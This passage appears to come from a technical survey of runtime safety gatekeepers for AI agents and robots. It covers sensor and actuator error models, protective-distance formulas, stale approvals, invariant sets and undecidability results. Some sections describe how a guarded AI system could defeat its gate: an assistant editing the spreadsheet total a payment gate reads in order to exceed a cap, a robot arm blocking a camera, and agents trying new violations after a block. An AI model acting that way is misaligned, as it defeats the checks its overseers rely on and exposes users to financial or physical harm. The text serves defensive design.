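With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute. Scarbro and Mangal replace it with a simpler set that contains it, defined by lower and upper limits on each state's probability. They compute these limits by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The worst case over the larger set is at least as bad as over the exact set, so the gatekeeper may block actions unnecessarily but never permits one that the exact set would rule out.

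Let β be the threshold, and let γ be the minimum probability that an action keeps the system within the safe set when the gatekeeper is right about the state. Under the theorem, the system remains safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)^H. This bound itself holds only with a chosen confidence, because the labelled sample may be unrepresentative. The bound shrinks quickly as H grows. Even if γ is 1, a threshold of 0.95 gives a bound of only 36% over 20 steps, and a threshold of 0.999 gives 37% after 100 seconds at ten decisions a second. The actual probability of staying safe may be much higher.

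### Four simulated systems

Scarbro and Mangal tested the method on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs for each combination of task and shield. A run failed if the system entered an unsafe state, and it got stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table gives the percentage of runs that failed and the percentage that got stuck, with each shield at the threshold that produced the fewest failures. The "single belief" shield treats the estimated error rates as exact. The "sampled beliefs" shield checks 500 beliefs drawn from the full set, so it can miss the worst one.

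| Task | States | Possible readings | Set of beliefs: failed / stuck | Sampled beliefs: failed / stuck | Single belief: failed / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet: follow a taxiway's centreline | 16 | 16 | 25.5 / 21.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 |
| Obstacle: cross a grid with obstacles | 50 | 3 | 5.5 / 80.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 16 / 52.5 |
| CartPole: balance a pole on a cart | 82 | 82 | too slow to run | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
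| Refuel: cross a grid on limited fuel | 344 | 29 | too slow to run | 0 / 100 | 0 / 84 |

The full method had fewer failures than the single-belief shield on the two tasks where it could run. In Obstacle it did so mostly by stopping, and only 14% of its runs finished safely, against 31.5% for the single-belief shield. In TaxiNet the advantage is less certain. When Scarbro and Mangal varied the width of the intervals and searched for the most damaging error rates within them, the lowest failure rates were 27% for the full method and 29.5% for the single-belief shield. The full method got stuck in 19.5% of those runs, and the single-belief shield in 0.5%.

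Among the TaxiNet shields that let a useful share of runs finish, even the best failed about a quarter of the time. Scarbro and Mangal suggest that a camera reading is often consistent with several positions, and no shield can recover information missing from the reading. In CartPole, by contrast, one reading nearly identifies the state, so all the shields performed about equally well.

The method does not scale far. In TaxiNet, one decision took 83 milliseconds, compared with 0.009 milliseconds for the single belief. With 82 states, the method was already too slow to use. Real machines also have continuous positions and speeds. The designer must first divide these into a finite number of states, and the theorem does not cover the errors this introduces.

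### Conformal shields

Conformal prediction is a simpler way to handle a network's mistakes. It replaces the network's single answer with a set of answers. The designer chooses a coverage, such as 99%, and uses labelled examples to work out how large the sets must be to contain the true answer that often. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), the shield permits an action only if it would be acceptable in every state in the set. This applies the bounded-error rule to a set that contains the true state most of the time.

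If the set includes positions on both sides of the taxiway's centreline, the aircraft may need to steer left from one position and right from another. No action is then acceptable for both positions, and the aircraft is stuck. Raising the coverage makes the sets larger and this outcome more common.

The safety theorem that Scarbro and colleagues prove applies only to a shield with exact readings. If the shield permits only actions whose risk, assuming the best possible behaviour afterwards, is at most λ, then the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. The theorem also assumes that the system starts in a safe state and never reaches a state where the shield blocks every action. The second of these assumptions can be false even with perfect perception, because a shield that looks only a fixed number of steps ahead may permit an action that leads to such a state.

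Scarbro and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for systems that can abort or hand over to a person. An aircraft on a taxiway, for example, can usually stop. Gatekeepers with a verified fallback do not need the assumption, as long as their model is right.

The conformal shield's safety guarantee has not yet been proved. Conformal prediction requires the labelled examples and the situations met in operation to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mixture of cases. A shield alters that mixture by changing where the aircraft goes. The interval method measures errors separately for each state, so its error rates do not depend on how often the aircraft visits each one.

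Scarbro and Mangal compared the two methods on a version of TaxiNet with simulated camera images. At its safest setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs, got stuck in 85.5% and finished 2% safely. The interval shield failed in 32%, got stuck in 46% and finished 22%. With lower coverage, the conformal shield finished 25% of runs and failed in the other 75%. The interval shield gets stuck less often, probably because it uses the history of readings and the probability of each state, which the conformal shield does not use.

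### Changed conditions

Both methods learn from labelled examples, and neither protects against a large change in the error rates. An interval allows for an unlucky sample from the conditions in which the engineers took the images, but not for conditions missing from the sample.

Suppose the engineers took all 300 images of the robot's workspace in daylight, and at dusk the network misses 5% of people. After a "clear" reading, the gatekeeper still computes a probability of 0.9995 that nobody is present. The correct figure at dusk is 0.9973, so a person is there about five times as often as the gatekeeper calculates. Collecting more daylight images would make matters worse, because after 3,000 of them without a miss, the limit on the miss rate would fall to 0.1% and the gatekeeper would permit more actions at dusk as well as by day.

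The engineers could measure the miss rate separately for each condition. With five kinds of lighting and four kinds of weather, testing 160 images per combination would take 3,200 images of people, with no misses. The gatekeeper would also have to identify the current condition, probably with another classifier that also makes errors.

An error bound can fail in the same way. The four-legged robot's 18% was measured on a laboratory floor, and the robot's feet might slip more on wet leaves. An advantage of a bound is that engineers can sometimes derive it from how the sensor works and then check whether the derivation's conditions hold.

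### Sensors that fail together

Adding a second sensor helps less when both sensors fail under the same conditions. If two cameras each miss 1% of people and their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in 10,000 cases. But if 0.5% of people stand in shadow too deep for either camera to detect them, both cameras miss the same person at least fifty times as often.

To show directly, at 95% confidence, that both cameras miss the same person no more than once in 10,000 cases, engineers need about 30,000 labelled images without a joint miss. Most designs rely instead on an argument that the sensors are different enough to make joint misses rare. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but say it is difficult to demonstrate a benefit in any particular case or to estimate its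 size.

Successive readings from one camera can also be wrong together. In the example with 29 test images, a single "clear" reading was not enough to permit the movement. If the gatekeeper treats a second "clear" as independent, it raises the probability that nobody is present from 0.995 to 0.9995 and permits the movement. But an image taken a tenth of a second after the first is almost identical to it, so a network that missed a person in a dark coat the first time will probably miss them again. The second reading should therefore barely change the probability.

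Scarbro and Mangal's method requires this kind of independence, because their model assumes that the probability of a reading depends only on the current state. A designer could satisfy that assumption by including the coat and the lighting in the state, which multiplies the number of states, or by counting a burst of similar images as one reading.

### Readings that the guarded system can influence

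A gatekeeper's proof covers every sequence of actions the guarded system might propose, but it usually assumes that sensor readings depend only on the world. If the guarded system can affect the readings, the proof needs the stronger premise that the sensors' error limits hold whatever the system has done before.

The premise fails most simply when the assistant can edit the data that the gate reads. Suppose the payment gate reads the day's total from a spreadsheet that the assistant can edit. The assistant pays a plumber £700, changes the total to zero and proposes paying another £1,000. The gate permits this because the recorded total would stay within the £1,000 cap, so the plumber receives £1,700 even though the gate's code worked correctly. To prevent this, the gate should take the total from its own log or from the payment provider's records, and the assistant must not be able to alter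 either. The list of approved email recipients needs the same protection.

A guarded system can also influence a sensor reading without writing it. A robot arm can hold a tray between the camera and a person, or turn a camera on its own wrist. An average miss rate doesn't protect against this. If the network misses 1% of people because it fails in a particular posture or light, a system that controls the posture or light could make it fail every time. Scarbro and Mangal tested their shields against error rates chosen to cause failures, but those rates stayed within the measured intervals.

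Assuming bounded error is more robust in this respect, because the rule covers every error up to the bound, whatever its cause. If the arm's motors can distort a position sensor by at most 1 centimetre, the designer can add 1 centimetre to the bound. This works only if there is a limit to how much the guarded system can distort the reading.

A gatekeeper that shares a perception system with the system it guards also shares its perception errors, even when the guarded system never interferes with a sensor. In many self-driving designs, one perception system builds a picture of the road, and both the planner and the gatekeeper use it. If perception misses a pedestrian, the planner proposes to drive on, and the gatekeeper checks the proposal against the same picture and permits it. The gatekeeper can catch errors in planning but not in perception. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that designers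 must either establish that the shared picture is accurate or give the gatekeeper a separate one that they can trust.

Automatic emergency braking takes the separate route. It uses a simple sensor such as radar and a model of how the car brakes, and engineers can give strong evidence that it works within a narrow range of conditions, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Its simplicity also makes it crude. It may brake hard for a cardboard box that the main system has correctly identified as harmless, and the car behind may then run into it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a layer between the two systems, with its own learned model of the road. That layer might classify the box early as a possible hazard and have the car change lanes, so that the emergency brake rarely has to act. They do not claim that this layer ensures safety.

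## The premise that actuators do what they are told

A gatekeeper that knows exactly where everyone is still depends on motors, brakes and wiring to carry out its decisions. The *actuator model* is the part of a safety proof that relates each command to what the machine then does. In the simplest version, the machine does exactly what the command specifies. A more realistic version allows a range of outcomes for each command, and it usually covers five things:

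- *Delay*: the longest time between a command and the start of its effect.
- *Limits*: the greatest force or speed that the actuator can produce, however large the command.
- *Inaccuracy*: the largest difference between the commanded and the actual movement.
- *Failure*: how often the actuator does nothing, sticks or moves without a command.
- *Withdrawal*: what the actuator does when commands stop arriving, for instance because the power or the connection has failed.

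The proof can treat all of these as disturbances, so the theorem's set D has to include every delay and error the actuators can produce. The fallback has to be safe under all of them too, since it often uses the same actuators as the guarded system.

### The protective distance

The robot arm's gatekeeper compares two regions of space, but many factories use a simpler rule that keeps a robot a minimum distance from any person. The formula for this distance comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, and is now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, the current standard for installing industrial robots (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*). ISO (2025) classes that annex as normative, so an installer who claims to meet the standard has to follow it.

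The formula adds six terms, which *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) sets out as

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds at which the person and the robot approach each other, T_r is the robot's reaction time and T_s its stopping time. S_s is the distance the robot travels while braking, C is an allowance for intrusion, and Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

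Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves at 1 metre per second. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes at a constant rate, stopping in a further 0.3 seconds.

| Term | Calculation | Metres | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 | Nobody approaches faster than 1.6 m/s, and the robot stands still after 0.4 s |
| Robot's travel while reacting | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 | Braking starts within 0.1 s, and the robot does not exceed 1 m/s before then |
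| Robot's stopping distance | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 | The brakes slow the robot evenly and stop it in 0.3 s |
| Intrusion allowance | given | 0.20 | A hand can reach at most 0.2 m past the detection boundary before the sensor registers it |
| Uncertainty about the person | given | 0.10 | The person's measured position is right to within 0.1 m |
| Uncertainty about the robot | given | 0.02 | The robot's measured position is right to within 0.02 m |
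| **Total** | | **1.21** | |

The largest term describes the person's movement, but it depends on how quickly the robot stops. A weaker brake therefore adds to the distance twice, because the robot travels further and the person has more time to approach.

Some of the numbers are conventions. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that a related standard, ISO 13855, fixes the approach speed at 1.6 metres per second for a walking body and 2 for a reaching hand or arm. At 2 metres per second, the total in the example would be 1.37 metres. For a light curtain, the same standard sets the intrusion allowance at 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects. The 0.2 metres in the table is the allowance when d is 39.

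A gatekeeper can also use the formula in reverse to find the highest speed that is safe at the current distance. With the same brakes and a person 1 metre away, the robot could move at up to 0.75 metres per second. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) uses a simpler version, in which a laser scanner monitors two zones. The robot runs at its normal speed when both are clear, slows in proportion as a person crosses the outer zone, and stops when the person enters the inner one. The filter in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) predicts the smallest distance over the whole stopping movement, because the gap may keep shrinking while the robot brakes.

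### Worn brakes

Suppose that wear stretches the stopping time from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. The person's travel rises to 0.96 metres and the robot's stopping distance to 0.25, so the required distance becomes 1.63 metres. A gatekeeper that still uses 1.21 metres will permit full speed with a person 1.21 metres away. In the worst case, the arm is still moving at almost half a metre per second when it hits them. The proof is still valid for a robot that stops in 0.3 seconds, but this robot now takes longer.

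Wear, heat, a heavier load or a different floor surface can change how a robot stops, according to *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's example, the required distance grows from 1.90 to 2.86 metres when braking weakens, the reaction slows by 0.06 seconds and the sensors become less certain. The weaker brakes account for 0.70 metres of the increase. A measured gap of 2 metres would meet the original requirement but is 0.86 metres too short for the new one.

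Yang and colleagues recommend calculating with a validated lower bound on braking force, not the force of new brakes. The designer of the arm could assume that it needs 0.5 seconds to stop, which would take up another 42 centimetres of floor space around it, or could keep the distance at 1.21 metres and limit the arm to 0.68 metres per second. Either choice covers brakes that lose up to 40% of their strength, but not brakes that lose half.

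A reasonable safety distance doesn't help if the stop never happens. Engineers handle this by duplicating parts and estimating how often they all fail. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens reference design for an emergency stop in which either of two monitored switches can cut the power. Its estimated rate of dangerous failure is 7.35 per billion hours, or about one failure in 15,500 years of continuous operation. A parallel standard gives 12.4 per billion hours for the same design. Both estimates depend on the makers' failure data and on assumptions about how likely the two switches are to fail from the same cause. A gatekeeper that relies on this stop can't offer a stronger guarantee than these estimates, however rigorous the proof about its code is.

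### Approvals that go stale

Software tools have actuator models too. When a payment gate permits a transfer, the proof assumes that the transfer happens once, in the permitted amount and under the conditions the gate checked, but those conditions can change before the money moves.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurance claims agent that may approve payouts below $5,000 without a senior reviewer. The agent approves a payout of $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior approval. If the payment system relies on the first approval, it acts on a decision that was valid when the agent made it but no longer is.

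A margin can cover the robot arm's delay because a person can move only a limited distance in 0.4 seconds. But an estimate can change by any amount at once, and no margin would be large enough to cover that, so the gate has to check again immediately before the payment.

In the design that Bhadane and colleagues propose, the gate stores each approval together with the facts and rules behind it, such as the amount, the threshold and the approver's authority. If any of them changes, the approval lapses, and it stays lapsed even if the old value returns. The component that holds the payment credentials asks the gate just before sending whether the approval is still current. Bhadane and colleagues prove that every consequential action then has a current approval at the moment of sending, under four assumptions:

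- Every such action passes through the gate.
- Every relevant change reaches the gate's log before the system sends an action that depends on it.
- Nobody alters the log or the stored rules.
- No change can enter the log between the final check and the sending of the action.

Good programming can ensure that the last assumption holds, but the second depends on the world outside the program. If the revised estimate is in an unread email, the gate permits the payment and the theorem is still true.

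The researchers replayed 42 hand-written cases through this gate and through a simpler one that never revisits an approval. In 15 cases an approval went stale. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect with the simpler gate and one with the new gate. In that one case, the facts changed after the gate had sent the action but before it was complete, so the system had to compensate for it. The new gate also referred 14 of 43 proposed actions to a person, compared with 5 for the simpler gate. Since the simpler gate could not recheck anything, the test mainly confirms that the design works as specified. Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary gate that applied its rules when sending an action could catch many of the same changes.

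The designer also has to decide which changes should cancel an approval. When the researchers cancelled a case's approval after any change to the case, five extra test cases full of irrelevant events produced 74 repeat checks and five needless cancellations. Cancelling only after changes to listed facts produced neither. But if the designer leaves a relevant fact off the list, the gate keeps relying on an approval after that fact has changed.

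### Replies that never arrive

A gate can also send a valid request, such as a bank transfer, and receive no answer. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have made the transfer but its reply was lost. The gate gets the same timeout in both cases.

Suppose the assistant tries to pay a plumber £700 and the reply is lost. The day's total is either £0 or £700, and the cap is £1,000. A careful gate treats this like an uncertain sensor reading and permits only what is safe in both cases. It can permit a further £300, bringing the total to £300 or £1,000. It has to block a second £700 attempt, because that could bring the total to £1,400. If the first transfer never happened and the assistant has no other way to pay, the plumber goes unpaid.

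Engineers avoid this dilemma by attaching an identifier, called an idempotency key, to each request. If the bank recognises the key from an earlier request, it returns the earlier result instead of paying again. The gate can then safely repeat the request, because the total will be £700 whether or not the first request arrived. The proof must also assume that the bank recognises repeated keys and that the assistant cannot request the same payment under a new key.

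Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier*, tested four policies for handling lost replies, using scripted requests and simulated suppliers. They ran each policy on 50 variants of 12 kinds of situation, for a total of 2,400 episodes. One policy tried another supplier after every error, so it carried out the action twice whenever the first supplier had acted but its reply was missing or unusable. In those cases, the researchers' own system stopped and recorded the outcome as unknown, so it never repeated an action at a second supplier.

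When the timeout occurred before the supplier had done anything, caution kept the system from completing any of the 50 requests, while the policy that always retried completed all of them without harm. When a supplier definitely refused, the cautious system could safely go to another supplier, and it completed all 50. A second program that followed the same cautious rules got the same results in every situation, so the benefit comes from the rules rather than anything special about the system.

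The gate also has to remember what it has sent. Waghmare and Sufi forcibly stopped and restarted their system in 60 episodes. All 60 ended with a report of success, but in 25 the action had happened twice. In 20 of those, the system had kept its records only in memory and lost them in the restart. In the other five, it had kept its records and went back to the right supplier, but the supplier did not recognise the repeated request. A payment gate therefore needs both a permanent record and a bank that recognises repeated requests, and it shouldn't take a report of success as evidence that a payment happened only once.

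### What a blocked action does

Ray states that treating a blocked call as an action with no external effect omits, among other things, the delay the block causes, the agent's ability to notice it, and any retries or changes to the agent's memory that follow.

For a simple cap on transfers, the omission does not weaken the proof, which holds whatever the agent proposes after a block. The omission matters much more when the gate relies on an imperfect classifier, because each block may lead the agent to try something else, and the classifier may miss the new attempt. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose proposals the classifier judges equally well. After a block, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. A designer cannot tell which of the two they have from recordings made without a gate.

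Ray also compared runs of the same tasks with and without a gate, using 389 pairs for each of two gates. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent and 5 succeeded only when it was present. With the more lenient one, the figures were 29 and 22, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. If the agent's answers vary at random from run to run, some of these attacks might also have succeeded in a second run without a gate.

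Blocking an action can do harm even if the agent never tries anything else. Suppose the assistant cancels a hotel booking to make a cheaper one, and the gate blocks the new payment because it would exceed the daily cap. The user is left without a room, although the assistant has broken no rule. The gate could avoid this by checking the cancellation and the new booking together before permitting either, much as the robot arm's gatekeeper checks each step together with the braking that follows. But the user might revoke the assistant's access between the two steps. The rule against sending anything after revocation would then forbid the new booking, so the designer has to decide in advance whether to make an exception for finishing a half-completed task.

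The first step can sometimes be reversed, but the reversal is another command that can itself be delayed or fail. For example, if the first step cancelled a hotel booking, the hotel may have sold the room before it can be rebooked.

### When no fallback is safe

For a robot arm, the equivalent of a blocked call is stopping, and the proof assumes that a stopped arm harms nobody. This is false if the arm has pinned someone's hand against the bench, because stopping keeps the hand there. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the robot rules in ISO 10218-2 treat such clamping separately from a collision in which the body part can recoil. ISO also includes provisions for moving a robot without drive power.

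A fallback that is right in most situations can cause harm in others. Yang and colleagues recall a driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its software had misjudged the situation and started to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback for a car that has to stop in traffic, but only if nobody is caught on the car. Before switching to a fallback, a gatekeeper has to confirm that such conditions hold, using the same sensors whose errors may have created the emergency.

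Most factory machines are safe without power, so cutting the power is a fallback that needs no working software. But a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power in mid-stride. Its safe state is to stand still and balance, which takes motors, sensors and a working control program. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap.

One study examined this premise with a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, in a small work area with a light curtain along its open side. When someone breaks the beam, a safety controller sends a stop command over a wireless link, and the robot's balancing program brings it to a standing stop. Established methods can estimate the failure rate of everything up to the point where the command leaves the safety controller. No such estimate exists for the balancing program, which runs on an ordinary computer inside the robot.

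A walking robot also takes longer to stop than an arm. If it has one foot in the air, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. The mechanical stop alone took between 0.3 and 1 second. Ding and colleagues put the worst case for the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, in which a person walks 1.76 metres. That total appears to include the wireless link's usual delay of up to 39 milliseconds, but the system allows up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost. A delay that long would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds, in which the person would walk about 2 metres.

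The robot also has to stop when commands no longer reach it. Its designers made it treat silence on the link as a stop command, so stopping doesn't depend on a message getting through. In 12 trials the researchers broke the connection in four different ways, and each time the robot came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. At 95% confidence, 12 successes rule out only a fall rate above about 22%. The Siemens switches, by comparison, have an estimated failure rate of a few per billion hours.

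A gatekeeper could predict whether the robot can still stop safely and intervene before it loses that ability. Ding and colleagues describe a learned monitor that does this, but its output is a probability based on data rather than a guarantee, and it cannot help if the balancing program itself crashes. For now, they recommend limiting walking speed to the range from which the robot can recover its balance, and using physical protection against falls. A factory might, for example, keep people further away than the robot's height plus the distance it could stagger before falling.

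## The premise that the effects of permitted actions are predicted correctly

Even with accurate sensors and reliable motors, a gatekeeper has to predict the effects of each permitted action, including whether a safe action will be available afterwards.

### Invariant sets

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most b metres per second squared. It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. If b is 5 and v is 20, that is 40 metres. If the car is 35 metres from the wall, it has not hit anything yet, but every available action now ends in a collision. Full braking only reduces the speed of impact to about 7 metres per second.

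A gatekeeper therefore has to keep the car within the set

C = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/(2b)},

which contains the states with enough room to stop. C is an invariant set, because from each of its safe states some available action, here full braking, keeps the system in the set whatever disturbances the model allows. While the car brakes, d shrinks by v metres per second and the stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks at the same rate, so a car that starts with enough room never runs out of it.

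With an invariant set, the gatekeeper has to look only one step ahead. Suppose it decides once a second, and the car is 69 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second. If the driver program proposes to speed up by 2 metres per second over the next second, the car would cover 21 metres and have 48 left, but it would then need 48.4 metres to stop, so the gatekeeper blocks the proposal. If the program proposes to hold the current speed, the car would have 49 metres left and need 40 to stop, so the gatekeeper permits it.

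This check depends on the model of the car's behaviour in two ways. The gatekeeper uses the model to predict the next state, and the designer used it earlier to calculate C. On a wet road where b is only 3, a car at 20 metres per second needs 67 metres to stop. The gatekeeper may predict the next second correctly and still let the car into a state from which it cannot stop in time, because it is using the boundary for a dry road.

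Most systems have no formula as simple as v²/(2b). If the model has a finite number of states, a program can find the largest invariant set by elimination. It starts with every state that is not a failure and deletes any state where every action might lead outside the remaining set. It repeats this until no more states can be deleted.

For example, suppose a toy car moves along a row of cells toward a wall and can change its speed by one cell per step before each move. If it has no free cells ahead and a speed of two, braking to one still takes it into the wall, so the first round deletes that state. If it has two free cells ahead and a speed of three, braking to two uses up both cells and leaves it in the state just deleted, so the second round deletes this state too. If the process deletes every state, no gatekeeper can guarantee safety in that model.

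### Small effects that add up

Payments need the same care, even when no single payment looks dangerous. A gate that compared each payment separately with the £1,000 cap would permit twenty £200 payments to one recipient in a day, so its state has to include the running total.

Ray keeps one counter per recipient per day. The states in which no counter exceeds its cap form an invariant set, because paying nothing always keeps the system in it.

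The designer's choice of what to count is a prediction about which effects belong together. If the gate counts by bank account and the plumber has three accounts, the plumber can receive £3,000 in a day. Information can build up in the same way. One email might mention the user's street and the next the house number, and a gate that examines each email separately would never find a full address. The gate can read the whole history of actions, but somebody has to write a rule that uses it.

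Actions that run at the same time can also combine badly. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but their €1,600 total exceeds the budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user has paid €900 for a trip that is no longer happening.

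A gate that counts only completed payments would permit both bookings, because neither payment has gone through when the gate checks the other booking. If the gate instead counted each payment as soon as it permitted it, it would block the hotel, but the user would still own the flight. Trofimov and Novikov suggest finding out the prices before buying anything, through a price query that has no effect or a provisional booking that expires. This isn't always possible. For example, an agent that negotiates for a user can't learn how the other side will react to an offer without sending it.

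Ray proves that for a useful class of rules with counters that only rise, a program can determine in advance whether a set of rules would ever block anything. Designers can use this as a basic check for mistakes. If the rules use two counters that can also fall, as a balance does after a refund, and can test whether each is zero, no program can answer that question for every such set of rules. The gate can still enforce these rules one payment at a time.

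### Models that allow at least what can happen

No designer can describe the world in full detail, so the gatekeeper uses a coarser model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a condition under which a safety proof about the coarse model also holds for the detailed system. They call a model that meets this condition a sound abstraction.

A cart is in a short corridor, and its position is its distance from a wall, from 0 to 5 cells. At position 0, the cart has hit the wall. The command "forward" moves it one cell, or two if the floor is slippery. The gatekeeper's model has only three states: "far" for positions 4 and 5, "near" for 1, 2 and 3, and "contact" for 0.

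| Real position | Where "forward" can lead | The same result in the model's terms | What the model allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (far) | 4 or 3 | far or near | far or near |
| 4 (far) | 3 or 2 | near | far or near |
| 3 (near) | 2 or 1 | near | near or contact |
| 2 (near) | 1 or 0 | near or contact | near or contact |
| 1 (near) | 0 | contact | near or contact |

The model is sound because in every row the fourth column includes everything in the third. In symbols, let f(x) be the set of states that can follow the real state x, let a translate real states into the model's terms, and let g give the model's predictions. The condition is

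a(f(x)) ⊆ g(a(x)) for every real state x.

After the world changes, the description of the result must always be one that the model allowed. If there are several commands, this condition must hold for each of them. Dalrymple and colleagues state the condition for systems that behave randomly, where the model must also allow for the real probabilities.

Every path the cart can take then has a matching path in the model, so if the gatekeeper's rules keep the model out of "contact", they also keep the cart from hitting the wall. The model must also keep failures separate from safe states. If it merged positions 0 and 1 into one state called "close", it could not distinguish hitting the wall from almost hitting it.

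Over-approximation makes the gatekeeper stricter than necessary. The cart cannot reach the wall in one move from position 3, but the model includes this as a possible outcome, so the gatekeeper blocks "forward" there. The designer can remove this restriction by giving position 3 its own state, but this makes the model larger.

An unsound model is much more dangerous. Suppose the designer tests the command only from position 3 and records that "near" always leads to "near". The gatekeeper then permits "forward" at position 1, and the cart hits the wall.

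### Levels of world model

Anyone can check the cart's table, because the example defines how the cart really behaves. For most real systems, nobody has a complete list of what can happen, so other evidence has to support the condition. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if designers succeeded in building it.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the design |
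| 1 | A learned simulator whose workings people cannot inspect |
| 2 | A learned system that generates causal models with probabilities, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models from sources such as the scientific literature |
| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, possibly machine-made, that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
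| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world |

The rule that the assistant must send nothing after the user revokes access comes close to level 5, because the gate can check it against its own log.

At level 4, the laws of physics replace f in the condition, and a proof replaces the evidence. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the computation to be immense. They also point out that physical laws would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

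They place models that engineers write by hand, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. This seems generous, because such models usually contain measured quantities, like the friction of a tyre, that no one has derived from fundamental laws. They expect designers will often have to rely on machine learning to model the economy or the behaviour of users. One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

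A designer can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. If that chance is at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system stays safe for n steps in the model, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that the real system stays safe for those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Like the bound for the interval shield, this lower bound shrinks quickly. With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and ten decisions a second, it is below 3% after an hour. To guarantee safety for a long period, the designer therefore has to justify a very small ε.

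### People as sets of possible behaviours

People are the hardest part of the world to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, and note that such a model would itself be a general artificial intelligence. They propose giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of these behaviours.

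The robot arm's gatekeeper already does this with its limit of 1.6 metres per second. The set covers people who are careless, startled or deliberately reaching for the arm, but is narrow enough for the arm to get work done.

A suitable set is harder to find for email recipients. Suppose the rule is that no stranger may learn the user's home address. If the set includes everything a recipient might do with an email, the gate must block every email that contains the address, including the one that tells the plumber where to come. If the designer assumes that approved recipients keep the address to themselves, the gate can permit the email to the plumber, but the guarantee fails if the plumber passes the address on. It is an open question whether designers can find sets for social behaviour that cover what people actually do without making the gate block useful actions.

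The model also has to include what people do in response to an action that the assistant later reverses. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent sends an offer to a supplier, the supplier acts on it, and the agent withdraws it. The withdrawal does not undo what the supplier has already done, such as buying materials. A model in which sending and withdrawing an offer cancel out would be wrong about this. No later action by the agent could fix the mistake, so the gate has to decide before the supplier sees the offer.

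### When the action is a program

AI assistants often write a program and ask to run it, so one permitted action can have millions of steps. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proves that this creates a problem even if the gatekeeper has an exact model of what each instruction does to the world.

In Pérez-Acle's setting, the gatekeeper reads the program's code before it runs and has unlimited time to do so. One operation is forbidden, and a program is safe if it never performs that operation. The gatekeeper uses a checkable rulebook, which means that every approval comes with a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The theorem is that no checkable rulebook can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one.

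The proof uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a second program that runs M silently and then, if M ever finishes, performs the forbidden operation. The second program is safe exactly when M runs for ever, and in that case a perfect rulebook would contain a certificate for it. One could therefore find out whether M halts by running M and searching for a certificate at the same time, since eventually either M would halt or the certificate would be found. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine for every program whether it halts, so the perfect rulebook cannot exist.

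Unsafe programs are easier to identify than safe ones. The gatekeeper can run a copy in isolation, and if the copy performs the forbidden operation after 500 steps, the record of that run certifies that the program is unsafe. But 500 steps without a violation don't show whether step 501 will be safe. Some rules have no complete rulebook for identifying either the programs that comply or the programs that violate them. Two examples are the rule that every customer must eventually get an answer and the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret.

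Such a program can be simple. One of Pérez-Acle's examples searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The program is safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody had proved or refuted the conjecture when Pérez-Acle wrote, and no counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so testing the program for a practical length of time would not have shown whether it was safe.

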